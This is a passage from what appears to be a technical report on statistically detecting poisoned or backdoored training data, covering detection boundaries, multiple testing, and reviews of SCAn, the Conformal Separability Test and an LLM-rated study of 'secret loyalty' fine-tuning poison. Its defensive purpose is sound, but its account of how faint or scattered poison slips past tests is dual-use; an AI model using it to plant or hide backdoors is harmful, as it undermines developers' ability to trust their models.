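However, classifier accuracy is a poor measure when contamination is rare. With sets of equal size, even the best possible classifier can exceed 50% accuracy by only ε/2. For ε = 0.01, that limit is 50.5%, and with 10,000 held-out examples the standard error is also half a percentage point. A better approach is to treat the classifier's output as a new score and run a tail-sensitive test on the held-out examples. If the classifier has learned to recognise the contaminated examples, they will be concentrated among the highest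 scores.

### Testing a thousand segments

All the limits so far apply to a single segment. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 segments, ten of which are contaminated as in Case A, and uses the average as the test. At the 5% level, the test flags nearly all ten, along with about 50 clean segments.

The Bonferroni correction divides the false-positive rate by the number of tests, so the developer flags a segment only if its p-value is below 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 1,000 segments to at most 5%. A segment's average must now be 3.9 standard errors above its clean value, up from 1.64, so the test is expected to find 8.7 of the ten contaminated segments.

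False-discovery-rate control is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits the average share of flagged segments that are clean to a chosen level, such as 5%. The usual method, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/1,000, and flags the k segments with the smallest p-values. In this example, the cutoff is about 0.0005, and the method flags an average of about 9.6 of the ten contaminated segments and 0.5 clean ones.

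| Rule | Contaminated segments flagged (of 10) | Clean segments flagged (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 8.7 | 0.05 |

The better rule depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If the developer only wants a list of segments for people to inspect, an average of half a wasted inspection matters little. If flagged segments are deleted automatically, Bonferroni may be the better choice. It also remains valid however the tests depend on one another, which is useful when all the segments are compared with the same reference, because errors in that reference affect every test.

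With 1,000 random shuffles, a tester can't get a p-value below about 0.001, so no segment could pass the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.00005. Reaching that cutoff would take about 20,000 shuffles per segment. The original version of higher criticism is useless here because its limit would be around 140. The approximate limit for Berk-Jones rises only from 3.1 to 4.9, but that is well above the 3.7 expected in Case B. A tester who would usually detect contamination in a single suspicious segment can therefore miss it when searching a thousand segments.

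Even if no segment passes the cutoff, the p-values can be informative together. Among 1,000 clean segments, about 50 should have p-values below 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 80 do, some segments probably differ from the reference, although the count doesn't show which. This is higher criticism applied to whole segments instead of examples, and Tukey's story about the 250 tests illustrates this use.

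The same corrections apply when a tester runs several scores on one segment. Dima and colleagues tested text features such as word count, sentiment and vocabulary separately, then combined them with a Bonferroni correction. With 11,000 texts per set, the combined test always detected a difference of four percentage points between mixtures but never one of three points. Word count alone detected the three-point difference 97% of the time. The correction made the combined test less sensitive than the best single feature, but the tester didn't need to know in advance which feature was best.

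### A small p-value is not a large effect

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. In a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a gap of 0.019 in a segment of 10,000 examples gives the same p-value, about 0.001, as a gap of 0.0019 in a segment of a million, because the gap times the square root of the segment size is 1.9 in both cases. The larger gap could come from several hundred contaminated examples per 10,000. The smaller one could come from a tenth of that rate, or only from a slight difference in subject matter.

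With enough data, harmless differences become significant too. Suppose a clean website discusses chemistry a little more than the reference does, and this raises its average score by 0.01 standard deviations. In 10,000 examples the difference is 1 standard error, which isn't significant. In a million examples it is 10 standard errors, which is stronger evidence of a difference than in Case A, even though the shift is only a fifth as large. The test result would correctly show that the distributions differ, but not whether contamination caused the difference.

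The p-value also doesn't show how large a change is or in which direction it went. In another experiment, Dima and colleagues had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, write 3,000 book reviews. They then added a line to its instructions calling it the brightest and happiest model ever, preceded by a request to ignore that line, and generated 3,000 more. The test on a sentiment score that runs from −1 to 1 gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵, but the average score fell by only about 0.10, a fifth of a standard deviation.

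A large p-value is just as easy to misread. In Case B, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test will usually find no significant difference even though the segment contains 100 contaminated examples. A tester should therefore report the size of the gap and where it lies in the distribution along with the p-value. For an unflagged segment, the tester should also report the smallest contaminated fraction the test could have detected.

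## How small and how faint a subset can any test find?

If contamination is both rare enough and faint enough, no test can find it. In the late 1990s, the statistician Yuri Ingster worked out the exact limit, and Jiashun Jin later found it independently, according to Donoho and Jin's review. The setting matches Cases A and B, except that the segment size n, the contaminated fraction ε and the shift μ can take any value.

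### A scale for rare and faint

A hundred contaminated examples are easier to find among 10,000 than among 10 million, so the theory measures both rarity and strength relative to n:

ε = n^(−β)

μ = √(2r ln n)

The number of contaminated examples is then n^(1−β). At β = 0 every example is contaminated, at β = 1/2 √n are, and at β = 1 only one is. The other number, r, measures the shift relative to √(2 ln n), which is roughly the largest score that clean data produce. At r = 1 the shift equals that score, and at r = 1/4 it is half of it. Case A has β = 0.33 and r = 0.05, and Case B has β = 0.5 and r = 0.22.

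Contamination is detectable when r lies above a curve that statisticians call the detection boundary:

r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

As n grows with β and r fixed, the best test's false-positive rate and its rate of missed contamination both fall to zero above the boundary. Below it, the two rates add up to nearly 1 for every test, which is no better than never flagging anything.

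The formulas come from counting high scores, as Donoho and Jin show. Suppose the tester counts the scores above √(2q ln n), where q sets how far out to look. Leaving out factors that change slowly with n, a clean segment has about n^(1−q) such scores, with a standard deviation of about n^((1−q)/2). The contaminated examples add about n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) more. Dividing the second by the standard deviation gives an excess of n to the power

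(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)²

As n increases, the excess grows without bound if this power is positive and disappears into the noise if it is negative. The power is largest at q = 4r, which means counting values above twice the shift. Its value there is r − (β − 1/2), which gives the first formula.

This works only up to r = 1/4. For larger shifts, twice the shift is above √(2 ln n), where there are almost no clean scores. It is then best to count the scores above √(2 ln n), and the test succeeds if some contaminated examples score that high, which gives the second formula.

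The calculation proves that a count can succeed above the boundary. The other half of the result, which is harder to prove, is that no test succeeds below it. Even the likelihood ratio test fails there, although it uses the exact values of ε and μ and is the best possible test.

In the range of the first formula, the boundary has a simpler form. If k examples are contaminated, the smallest detectable shift is

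μ = √(ln(n/k²))

### Detecting without identifying

A second boundary, r = β, marks where a tester can start to pick out the contaminated examples. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (Klaus and Strimmer, 2011) expresses it as a shift of √(2 ln(1/ε)). At that shift, an example that scores exactly μ is about equally likely to be contaminated or clean. With a smaller shift, an example whose score is typical of contaminated examples is more likely to be clean.

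The two boundaries divide all cases into three regions:

- **Undetectable** (r below the detection boundary): no test on these scores can tell the segment from a clean one.
- **Detectable but not identifiable** (r between the detection boundary and β): a test can show that the segment is contaminated, but no limit on single scores separates out the contaminated examples.
- **Identifiable** (r above β): a limit on single scores can flag a useful share of the contaminated examples without burying them among clean ones.

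The middle region is where a whole distribution can reveal contamination that a per-example threshold misses. Case B is in this region. With 1% of examples contaminated, identification needs a shift of about 3.0, but Case B's is 2. A tester who knew everything about Case B and flagged each example that was more likely contaminated than clean would catch about 10 of the 100 contaminated examples, along with 5 clean ones.

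Identification improves gradually past the identification boundary. If the shift in Case B were 3, the same rule would catch about 49 of the 100 contaminated examples and flag 12 clean ones. At a shift of 4 it would catch 80, and at 6 nearly all of them. Klaus and Strimmer simulated this setting with shifts from 3 to 6, and also tried a cutoff at the score where the excess measured by higher criticism is largest. At a shift of 3, that cutoff produced many more false positives, and the number varied widely from run to run.

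Above a third, much higher boundary, r = (1 + √(1 − β))², a tester can recover almost all the contaminated examples. In Case B, that would take a shift of about 7.3.

More data helps with detection, as in Case A, but not with identification. The identification boundary depends only on the contaminated fraction ε, so a segment ten times as large with the same ε is just as hard to clean by score.

Some familiar procedures miss contamination in part of the middle region. When β is below 3/4, the first formula allows detection of fainter contamination than the second, but a test that uses only the largest score is still limited by the second. Donoho and Jin prove that false-discovery-rate control, applied to single examples, has the same weakness. It relies on individual examples that stand out, and there are few of these in the middle region.

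### When contamination is common

For β below 1/2, a segment has more than √n contaminated examples, and simple tests are enough. The average moves by εμ√n standard errors, which grows with n if the shift μ is fixed or shrinks slowly enough. In a segment of a million examples with 1% contaminated, the average moves by 10μ standard errors, so a shift of 0.3 moves it by 3.

The average fails if half the contaminated scores move up and half move down. The scores still become more spread out, so the tester can use their variance instead. In the same segment, a shift of 0.65 in either direction raises the variance by about 3 standard errors. Cai and Wu (2012) note in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that the sample average reaches the detection limit when the shifts all go one way, and the sample variance does when they go both ways. The contamination has to be stronger or more common for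 the variance to detect it.

These tests lose their power when β > 1/2, because the contaminated examples are too few to move an average by one standard error as n grows. Fisher's method, which combines p-values by adding up their logarithms, fails in the same range for the same reason.

### Reaching the limit without knowing what to look for

The likelihood ratio test needs the values of ε and μ, which are unknown in practice, and it can fail if the values are wrong. Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism has the same detection boundary without using either value. Higher criticism tries every threshold, but it loses little power by doing so in large samples, because above the boundary the excess from contamination grows like a power of n, far faster than the largest excess in clean data.

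Cai and Wu extend the boundary to distributions that need not be bell curves. Take a score so high that only a fraction n^(−s) of clean examples exceeds it, and suppose contaminated examples are n^γ times as common as clean ones around that score. The same counting argument applies. As long as some clean examples score that high (s up to 1), the contamination is detectable there if

β < 1/2 + γ − s/2

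The tester may use whichever score gives the largest right-hand side, so detectability depends on how much more common contaminated examples are than clean ones at that score. The average shift matters only through its effect on this ratio. Cai and Wu also prove that higher criticism reaches the limit for a wide range of contaminated distributions when the clean scores follow a known bell curve and β is above 1/2. For β below 1/2, an earlier result by Cai, Jeng and Jin covers the shifted bell curve, and Cai and Wu leave the general case open.

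Contamination can be detectable even if it doesn't raise the average score. If contaminated scores have the same average as clean ones but twice the standard deviation, higher criticism applied to both tails can detect them in large samples whenever there are clearly more than about n^(1/4) of them. If the shifts vary from example to example and are on the scale of √(2 ln n), the detection boundary depends only on the largest shift. In theory, then, an attacker who disguises only some of the poison badly is as easy to detect as one who disguises all of it badly. In samples of ordinary size, the share of badly disguised examples would matter too.

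Detection is harder when scores have long tails, as perplexity does. Donoho and Jin also analyze the double exponential distribution, which has many more extreme values than a bell curve. The boundary there is r = 2(β − 1/2), with r now defined by μ = r ln n, and the best place to count is at the shift itself instead of at twice the shift. For 250 contaminated examples in 100 million, the smallest detectable shift rises from 2.7 standard deviations for a bell curve to about 5.2. Taking logarithms of the scores does not change the result, because higher criticism uses only p-values, which depend on the order of the scores.

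### Why the choice of segments matters

Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant their backdoor. If a collection of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and the tester compares the whole collection with a clean background, then ε is 0.0000025 and β is 0.70. The boundary is r = 0.20, a shift of about 2.7 standard deviations.

If all 250 poisoned documents come from one source of 100,000 documents and the tester examines only that source, the contaminated fraction is 0.25%, β is 0.52, r is 0.02, and the boundary falls to a shift of about 0.7. The simpler formula gives the same answers, √(ln 1,600) = 2.7 for the whole corpus and √(ln 1.6) = 0.7 for the single source. The boundary falls because the tester has excluded 99.9 million clean documents whose chance variation was hiding the poisoned ones.

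These boundaries are too optimistic for samples of this size. The table also gives the approximate shift at which the modified version of higher criticism would detect the 250 documents about 80% of the time, at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Documents examined | Contaminated fraction | Detection boundary | Shift needed in practice | Identification boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
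| 1 million | 0.025% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 25,000 | 1% | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

(In the last row β is below 1/2, so the boundary is the shift that moves the average by one standard error.)

Choosing a good segment helps a lot in practice, though less than the theory suggests. Testing the right source instead of the whole collection lowers the required shift from 3.6 to 2.1. A tester who doesn't know which source is right has to test all 1,000, and a Bonferroni correction then raises the required shift to about 2.4.

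Higher criticism has a smaller advantage over a strict filter. Within the source of 100,000 documents, a test on the highest score alone would need a shift of about 2.4 to do as well as higher criticism does at 2.1. In the whole collection the two tests hardly differ, because 250 documents in 100 million is close to the range where testing the highest score alone works as well as any other test. For poison this rare, isolating the right segment helps more than refining the test.

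Testing each source separately doesn't help if the poison is spread evenly. If the 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random over 1,000 sources of 100,000 documents each, nearly 800 sources would have none, and most of the others would have just one. Finding a single document among 100,000 takes a shift of about 4.8, so the tester would do better to examine the whole collection at once.

The same is true when evenly spread poison is plentiful. Suppose 250,000 of the 100 million documents are contaminated, or 250 in every source. Dividing the data by source only leaves fewer examples in each test. Within one source, a tester still needs a shift of about 2.1. Across the whole collection, a shift of μ moves the average by 25μ standard errors, so a shift of 0.1 moves it by 2.5. To detect that movement, the tester must know the clean average precisely enough.

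The best segment to test is the smallest one that still holds most of the poison, but the tester doesn't know which one that is. Testing the data at several sizes, such as single sites, groups of sites and the whole collection, guards against a bad guess about size, but each test then needs a somewhat stricter threshold.

### What the theory takes for granted

The boundary describes the limit as n grows, and real samples can be far from that limit. In the example, the formula √(ln(n/k²)) gives a smallest detectable shift of zero for 250 contaminated documents in 62,500, which can't be right because documents with no shift are indistinguishable from clean ones.

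Donoho and Jin warn that contamination above the boundary can still be hard to detect, even in very large samples. With √n contaminated examples and r = 0.05, which lies above the boundary, the expected excess at the best limit is only 1.6 standard deviations for a million scores. For ten billion it is 2.3, still below the 2.5 that the large-sample formula gives for the largest excess in clean data. With r = 0.1, the excess is 2.8 for a million scores and 6.1 for ten billion. In 100 simulations of the earlier example with a million scores, higher criticism separated clean from contaminated samples well.

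In their later review, Donoho and Jin report that the zone between easy and hopeless cases is fairly narrow in reasonably large samples, but in the table above the shift needed in practice is about 1 to 1.4 standard deviations higher than the boundary. The boundary shows how rarity trades off against strength, but a tester should simulate the actual test at the actual sample size before claiming that it can detect a subset.

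The theory also assumes that the tester knows the background distribution exactly, which is seldom true of web text.

Finally, it assumes that the examples are independent. Web documents often are not, because sites copy one another and pages on the same site share templates. If every document in a source of 100,000 appears four times, the source has only 25,000 distinct documents, and the standard deviation of any count doubles. An excess of 4.2 standard deviations shrinks to 2.1, and a tester who overlooks the copies will flag clean sources far too often. Donoho and Jin cite work by Hall and Jin which found that higher criticism can perform poorly when scores are strongly correlated. Hall and Jin also found that a tester who knows the correlations can use them to improve the test. Removing duplicates before scoring is the simplest partial remedy for web text, but it leaves the weaker dependence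 between pages on the same site.

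## What happened when such tests were tried on contaminated training data?

The detection limits above apply when the tester knows how clean examples score. With real training data, the tester first has to build a score and then estimate how clean examples are distributed on it, and either step can go wrong. Labelled images are convenient for testing this, because researchers can train hundreds of small image classifiers, with and without poisoned examples, and count the errors.

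### Comparing a clean model with a suspect one

The Conformal Separability Test, which Warren and colleagues published in January 2025, needs a clean data set and a suspect one. It checks whether both support the same label for a new image. If they support no label in common, the image probably carries a trigger that someone planted in the suspect data.

The test uses conformal prediction, a method that turns almost any score into a p-value. Here, the score measures how badly an image and a label fit a data set, and the p-value is the share of examples in that data set that fit at least as badly. If 30 of 1,000 examples fit at least as badly as a particular image does with the label "stop sign", the p-value of that label is 0.03.

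These p-values are valid if the new image and the examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. The new image is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its correct label gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. A network usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so a new image ranked against them is no longer equally likely to take any place. The usual remedy is to train the network on one batch of data and then use it, unchanged, to rank other examples.

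The test has five steps.

1. Train one network on the clean data and another of the same design on the suspect data.
2. Take an image that neither network has seen, and compute two p-values for every possible label, one from each data set.
3. For each label, keep the smaller of the two p-values.
4. Take the largest of the numbers kept.
5. If it is no higher than a chosen threshold, such as 0.05, flag the image.

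Here is an invented example, a photograph of a stop sign with the attacker's sticker on it.

| Label | p-value, clean data | p-value, suspect data | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Yield | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The largest number in the last column is 0.02, so no label is plausible under both data sets, and the test flags the photograph. Without the sticker, "stop" might get 0.80 and 0.75, and the test would pass the photograph with a result of 0.75.

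Warren and colleagues calculate the score by dividing the entropy of the network's output by the part of that entropy that comes from the label in question. Entropy here measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the labels.

### What the theorem guarantees

Part of the guarantee limits false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, each data set rules out the correct label of a clean image at most 5% of the time. Warren and colleagues multiply the two chances of keeping the label, 0.95 × 0.95, and conclude that the test flags at most 9.75% of clean images. This assumes the two data sets are independent, which they can't strictly be if both include the same test image. The problem hardly matters, because adding the two 5% error rates gives a limit of 10% without assuming independence.

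The main theorem is that any effective poisoning of a data set is detectable. It holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, and the test runs in a reasonable time. An earlier method with a guarantee had to solve a problem that can take exponentially long.

Warren and colleagues call an attack effective on an image if the attacker's label is the only plausible one under the poisoned data and is not plausible under the clean data. The two lists of plausible labels then have nothing in common, which is the condition the test detects. The proof is therefore short, and the guarantee covers only attacks that meet this definition.

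Suppose that, in the stop sign example, the poisoned data give "speed limit" a p-value of 0.60 and "stop" 0.30. The car reads the sign as a speed limit, so the attack has worked. But "stop" is still plausible under both data sets, so the test does not flag the image.

The theorem also assumes that the clean data are exchangeable, that every example has a label from a finite set, and that the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones. Pretraining text has no such labels, and an attacker who posts new web pages adds examples.

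### Results on traffic signs and photographs

Warren and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign images in 43 classes. The attack pasted a 7×7-pixel patch onto 32×32-pixel images and changed their labels. The reference was the same training set without the patches. For each share of poisoned training images, they ran the test on 500 clean and 500 patched images not used to train the networks. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.05.

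| Poisoned share | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: patched images missed | CIFAR-10: clean images flagged | GTSRB: attack success | GTSRB: patched images missed | GTSRB: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 90.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
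| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |

(The 10% success rate without poison is no mystery. About one CIFAR-10 image in ten belongs to the attacker's chosen class anyway.)

The test's miss rate tracks the attack's success more closely than it tracks the share of poisoned data. With 0.002% poison, the attack half worked on CIFAR-10, where the test found about half of the patched images, and failed on GTSRB, where the test found almost none. The theorem would lead us to expect this. The test may be enough for someone who only cares about poison that changes the model, but it can't show that a data set is free of poison.

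The smallest shares are less impressive than they look, because the experimenters chose new images to patch in each pass through the data. A share of 0.01% is five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but the network saw far more than five different patched images over a full training run.

A stricter threshold can also increase misses. On GTSRB with 1% poison, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 raised the miss rate from 1.7% to 14.3%, because more labels then count as plausible and the two lists overlap more often.

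Warren and colleagues also tested Witches' Brew, an attack that leaves all labels correct but makes tiny changes to some training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image. Across 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, with 1.1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 35% of the time. At a threshold of 0.15, the test missed 9% and falsely flagged 3%. If the 9% refers to the successful attacks, it is only about three cases, so the true miss rate could be quite different.

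These verdicts all concern single images, but a tester can also judge a whole segment by counting its flagged images. At the CIFAR-10 error rates in the last row, a new, clean segment of 10,000 images would produce about 160 flags, with a standard deviation of 12.5. If 1% of the images were patched, the segment would produce about 257 flags, nearly 8 standard deviations more, although more than half of the flagged images would be clean.

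The figure of 160 is uncertain because it comes from 8 false alarms among 500 clean images, which gives it a standard error of about 56 flags. Including this uncertainty reduces the excess to about 1.7 standard errors, which is barely significant at the 5% level.

### One group or two?

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, had earlier built a test that assesses a segment of data as a whole, in this case a class of images. Their Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn) tests whether the images in a class look like one group or two.

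Tang and colleagues designed it after finding a way around older defences. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the trigger dominates the network's representation of an image (the list of numbers its second-to-last layer produces). Poisoned images then form a separate clump that is easy to find. Tang and colleagues hid the clump by adding some images that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. The network had to learn that the trigger changes the answer only for images from one class, and its representations of poisoned and clean images became hard to tell apart.

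Activation clustering, the older method that splits each class in two, did badly against this attack. When Tang and colleagues tuned it to catch 95% of the poisoned classes in GTSRB, it also flagged 77.5% of the clean ones, compared with none against the ordinary attack.

SCAn uses information from the other classes. It treats each representation as the sum of an identity, which all images in the class share, and a variation. In face recognition, the identity is whose face it is, and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression. People smile in much the same way whoever they are, so the variation should have the same distribution in every class.

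1. Run the images through the trained network and record their representations.
2. Use a small clean set to estimate how representations vary within a class. The calculation alternates between guessing the identity and variation of each image and updating the estimated spread of both.
3. For each class, fit a single group with this variation around one centre.
4. Fit two groups with the same variation around two centres. Start from a random split, compute the centres, move each image to the group it fits better, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
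5. Compute how much better two groups fit than one.
6. Compare this improvement with the improvement in the other classes.

The fifth step is a likelihood-ratio test. Tang and colleagues assume bell curves for the variation, so twice the logarithm of the ratio reduces to

J = sum over images of (squared distance from the single centre − squared distance from the centre of the image's own group)

with distances measured in units of the clean variation.

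J is large even for clean classes, because two centres always fit better than one. If each representation were a single number and clean ones followed a bell curve, splitting a clean class of 5,000 images down the middle would give a J of about 3,200. In the sixth step, SCAn therefore subtracts the median J of all classes, divides by a measure of spread that a few extreme classes can't distort, and flags a class if the result exceeds about 7.4.

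The same simplified case shows how large a contaminated subset has to be for the test to detect it. If 10% of the 5,000 images lie 6 standard deviations from the rest, separating them gives a J of about 16,000, well above the 3,200 or so expected without contamination. If only 1% do, separating them gives about 1,800. Splitting the clean images in half still gives a higher J, about 3,600, which is only slightly more than without contamination. A per-example threshold would catch nearly all of these contaminated images because each lies so far from the clean ones.

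### How well SCAn worked

On GTSRB, Tang and colleagues attacked each of the 43 classes in turn with 32 different triggers, training 1,376 networks with the targeted attack and another 1,376 with the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, they trained 320 networks with each attack. SCAn used 1,000 clean images as its reference. At the setting that caught 95% of poisoned classes, it flagged 0.15% of clean GTSRB classes under the targeted attack. It flagged no clean classes under the ordinary attack on GTSRB or under either attack on CIFAR-10.

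Poisoned images made up a large share of each attacked class, though. On GTSRB they were 2% of the whole training set, but all 800 went into one class. An average class has about 930 images, so close to half of the attacked class was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 poisoned images were added to a class of 5,000, making up about one in six. We can therefore infer little from these error rates about a segment with 1% contamination.

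SCAn had looser requirements for its reference set. Under the targeted attack, a clean set amounting to 0.3% of the data was enough to separate the poisoned class from the others. SCAn still worked when an attacker had contaminated 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class.

SCAn was more vulnerable to attacks on many classes at once. With a clean set of 1% of the data, it started to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class. With a clean set of 18%, it could handle attacks on 21 of the 43 GTSRB classes. If more than half the classes are poisoned, the median class is poisoned too, so a poisoned class no longer stands out.

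A class can contain two groups without being poisoned. In a face dataset, Tang and colleagues found higher values for people whose photographs included both baby and adult pictures. Those values were still well below those for poisoned classes, but a source of ordinary web data can easily contain two kinds of material.

### Doing without clean images

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) describes a newer method that does not need a clean set. It starts by training a very small network on the suspect data. The network is too simple to recognise cats or trucks well but can learn a fixed trigger, so the images it classifies most confidently are likely to be poisoned.

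For each class, the method treats the 20 images that the network classifies most confidently as suspects and those it classifies least confidently as presumably clean. It finds the pixel that matters most to the network's decisions about the suspects, then uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare that pixel's importance in the two groups. If the p-value is below 0.01, the method flags the class as suspicious.

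With only 20 suspects, the two cumulative curves must differ by at least about 0.35 to reach that level. A gap this large is very unlikely in a random sample with a few per cent contamination. The test can work here because the small network has already gathered the poisoned examples into one group.

However, the 1% level is not a true false-positive rate, because the method picks the pixel for its importance to the suspects and then tests it on the same suspects. A clean class can easily look unusual too. As a later check, the method reconstructs the trigger, using the fact that a fixed pattern makes some pixels nearly identical across the poisoned images, and pastes it onto images from other classes. If their predicted labels don't change, it discards the pattern. Otherwise it trains a detector to pick out individual poisoned images.

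Aseervatham and colleagues compared their method with SCAn on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 images each. They poisoned 10% of the training data in every experiment and gave SCAn ten clean images per class. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned images found with the share of flagged images that are poisoned. A perfect score is 100. Blended triggers are partly transparent.

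| Attack | Data | SCAn | Variance-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class, solid trigger | CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| One class, solid trigger | Tiny ImageNet | 97.4 | 99.0 |
| One class, blended trigger | CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| One class, blended trigger | Tiny ImageNet | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| All classes, solid trigger | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 93.6 |
| All classes, solid trigger | Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 66.5 |
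| All classes, blended trigger | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 73.3 |
| All classes, blended trigger | Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 17.2 |

SCAn's zeros fit its reliance on comparing each class with the others, because no class is normal when all are poisoned in the same way.

The new method scored zero when the attacker poisoned every class of Tiny ImageNet with a trigger that was 90% transparent. AGPD, a rival method that uses ten clean images per class, scored 20.8 on the same test and did better on average against blended triggers in all classes. So a few clean images still helped when the contamination was faint and widespread.

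The near-perfect scores in the one-class experiments again come from heavily contaminated segments. On CIFAR-10, about 5,000 poisoned images were added to a class of 5,000, so roughly half the class was poisoned. On Tiny ImageNet, about 10,000 were added to a class of 500, so about 95% was poisoned. When all classes were attacked, only about a tenth of each class was poisoned and the scores were much lower, but the experiments don't show how much of the drop is due to the smaller share.

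### Comparing whole batches

SCAn and the variance-based method test for particular patterns. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) studied the broader problem of dataset shift, which is any difference between a system's training data and the data it receives later. They altered different shares of several data sets by different amounts, changing either the examples or the proportions of the labels, and compared ways of detecting the change.

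Across these changes, a two-sample test on the output of an already trained classifier worked best. A classifier can reduce a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to ten, one for each class, which are much easier to compare. Rabanser and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the two batches apart, which was more useful for describing a change and judging whether it was harmful.

A rough calculation shows that the amount of data needed grows quickly as the share of altered examples falls. Suppose a tester runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the ten outputs, with a Bonferroni correction that raises the limit from 1.36 to 1.73. The gap between the curves can't exceed the altered share, so two batches of equal size would need at least about 600 examples each to reach the limit when 10% are altered, 60,000 when 1% are, and 6 million when 0.1% are. A test that gives more weight to the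 tails would need far fewer if the altered examples lay entirely outside the clean range.

Dima and colleagues later followed a similar plan with text, but they mixed the writing of two language models, so their results show how well such tests detect a change of author rather than poisoned data.

### Conversations rated by a language model

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) reports ratings of poisoned conversations meant for fine-tuning. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, rated each conversation as training data on a scale from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning).

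Lamerton and Roger drew 100 conversations at random from each of several mixes of poisoned and ordinary conversations, then checked how many of those with the top rating were poisoned. The table's last column adds how often a clean sample of 100 would have at least as many top ratings as the mixed sample, if 2% of clean conversations get one.

| Contaminated fraction | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Chance of as many in a clean sample |
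|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 5% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 32% |

The 2% figure is estimated from the same data, since each sample contained two clean conversations with the top rating. The seven top ratings at the highest fraction are good evidence of contamination, but the three at the lowest fraction are very weak evidence, because about one in three clean samples would have at least that many.

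The rating also missed many of the poisoned conversations. A sample of 100 should contain about 12.5, 6.3 and 3.1 of them at the three fractions, but only 5, 3 and 1 got the top rating, about 40% overall. Some of the others may have been rated 4, which would still help a test that uses the whole distribution of ratings, but Lamerton and Roger report only the top ratings.

Lamerton and Roger argue that even at the lowest fraction, one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable when a reviewer has only three conversations to read and the poison is obvious, but it becomes impractical when contamination is rarer. If only three of 10,000 conversations were poisoned, a reviewer would have to read about 200 conversations with the top rating to find perhaps one of the three.

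A larger sample would make the count much more informative. If the rates at the lowest fraction stayed the same and the sample grew to 10,000, it would contain 300 top ratings. A clean sample would contain about 200, with a standard deviation of 14, so the excess would be 7 standard deviations. Fewer than one clean sample in a billion would match it. This is because chance variation would be small compared with the difference between 3% and 2%, even though the judge model would be no better at recognising poison.

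A sample of about 1,400 conversations would be enough to detect that difference 80% of the time at the 5% level. If the contaminated fraction were ten times smaller, the difference would shrink to a tenth of a percentage point, and the tester would need about 120,000.

All of this assumes the tester knows that the clean rate is 2%. Every mix that Lamerton and Roger rated contained poison, so the only evidence about the clean rate is six top ratings among roughly 280 clean conversations. That gives an estimate of 2.2% with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so a segment with a rate of 3% could easily be clean. If the tester also had 10,000 clean conversations from the same kind of source, the excess in the larger sample would be about 4.5 standard errors, which is still convincing. With only 1,000 clean conversations, it would be about 2.2 standard errors, and roughly one clean segment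 in 60 would show an excess at least that large.

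## Once a segment is flagged, how much of it is contaminated, and which examples?

A flag shows only that a segment's scores differ from the reference. To decide what to do, a developer also wants to know the contaminated fraction, ε, and, if possible, which examples to remove.

If the tester knows how both clean and contaminated examples score, a single count is enough to estimate ε. Let p₀ be the share of clean examples that score above some limit, p₁ the share of contaminated ones, and q the share of the whole segment. Since q = (1 − ε)p₀ + εp₁,

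ε = (q − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

In Case B, about 29 of the 10,000 examples score above 3, so q is 0.0029. With p₀ = 0.00135 and p₁ = 0.159, the formula gives an ε of about 1%, which is correct. The standard error is 0.34 percentage points.

Maximum likelihood makes use of every score. It picks the ε that makes the observed scores most probable, which is the value that maximises

Σ ln[(1 − ε)f(xᵢ) + εg(xᵢ)]

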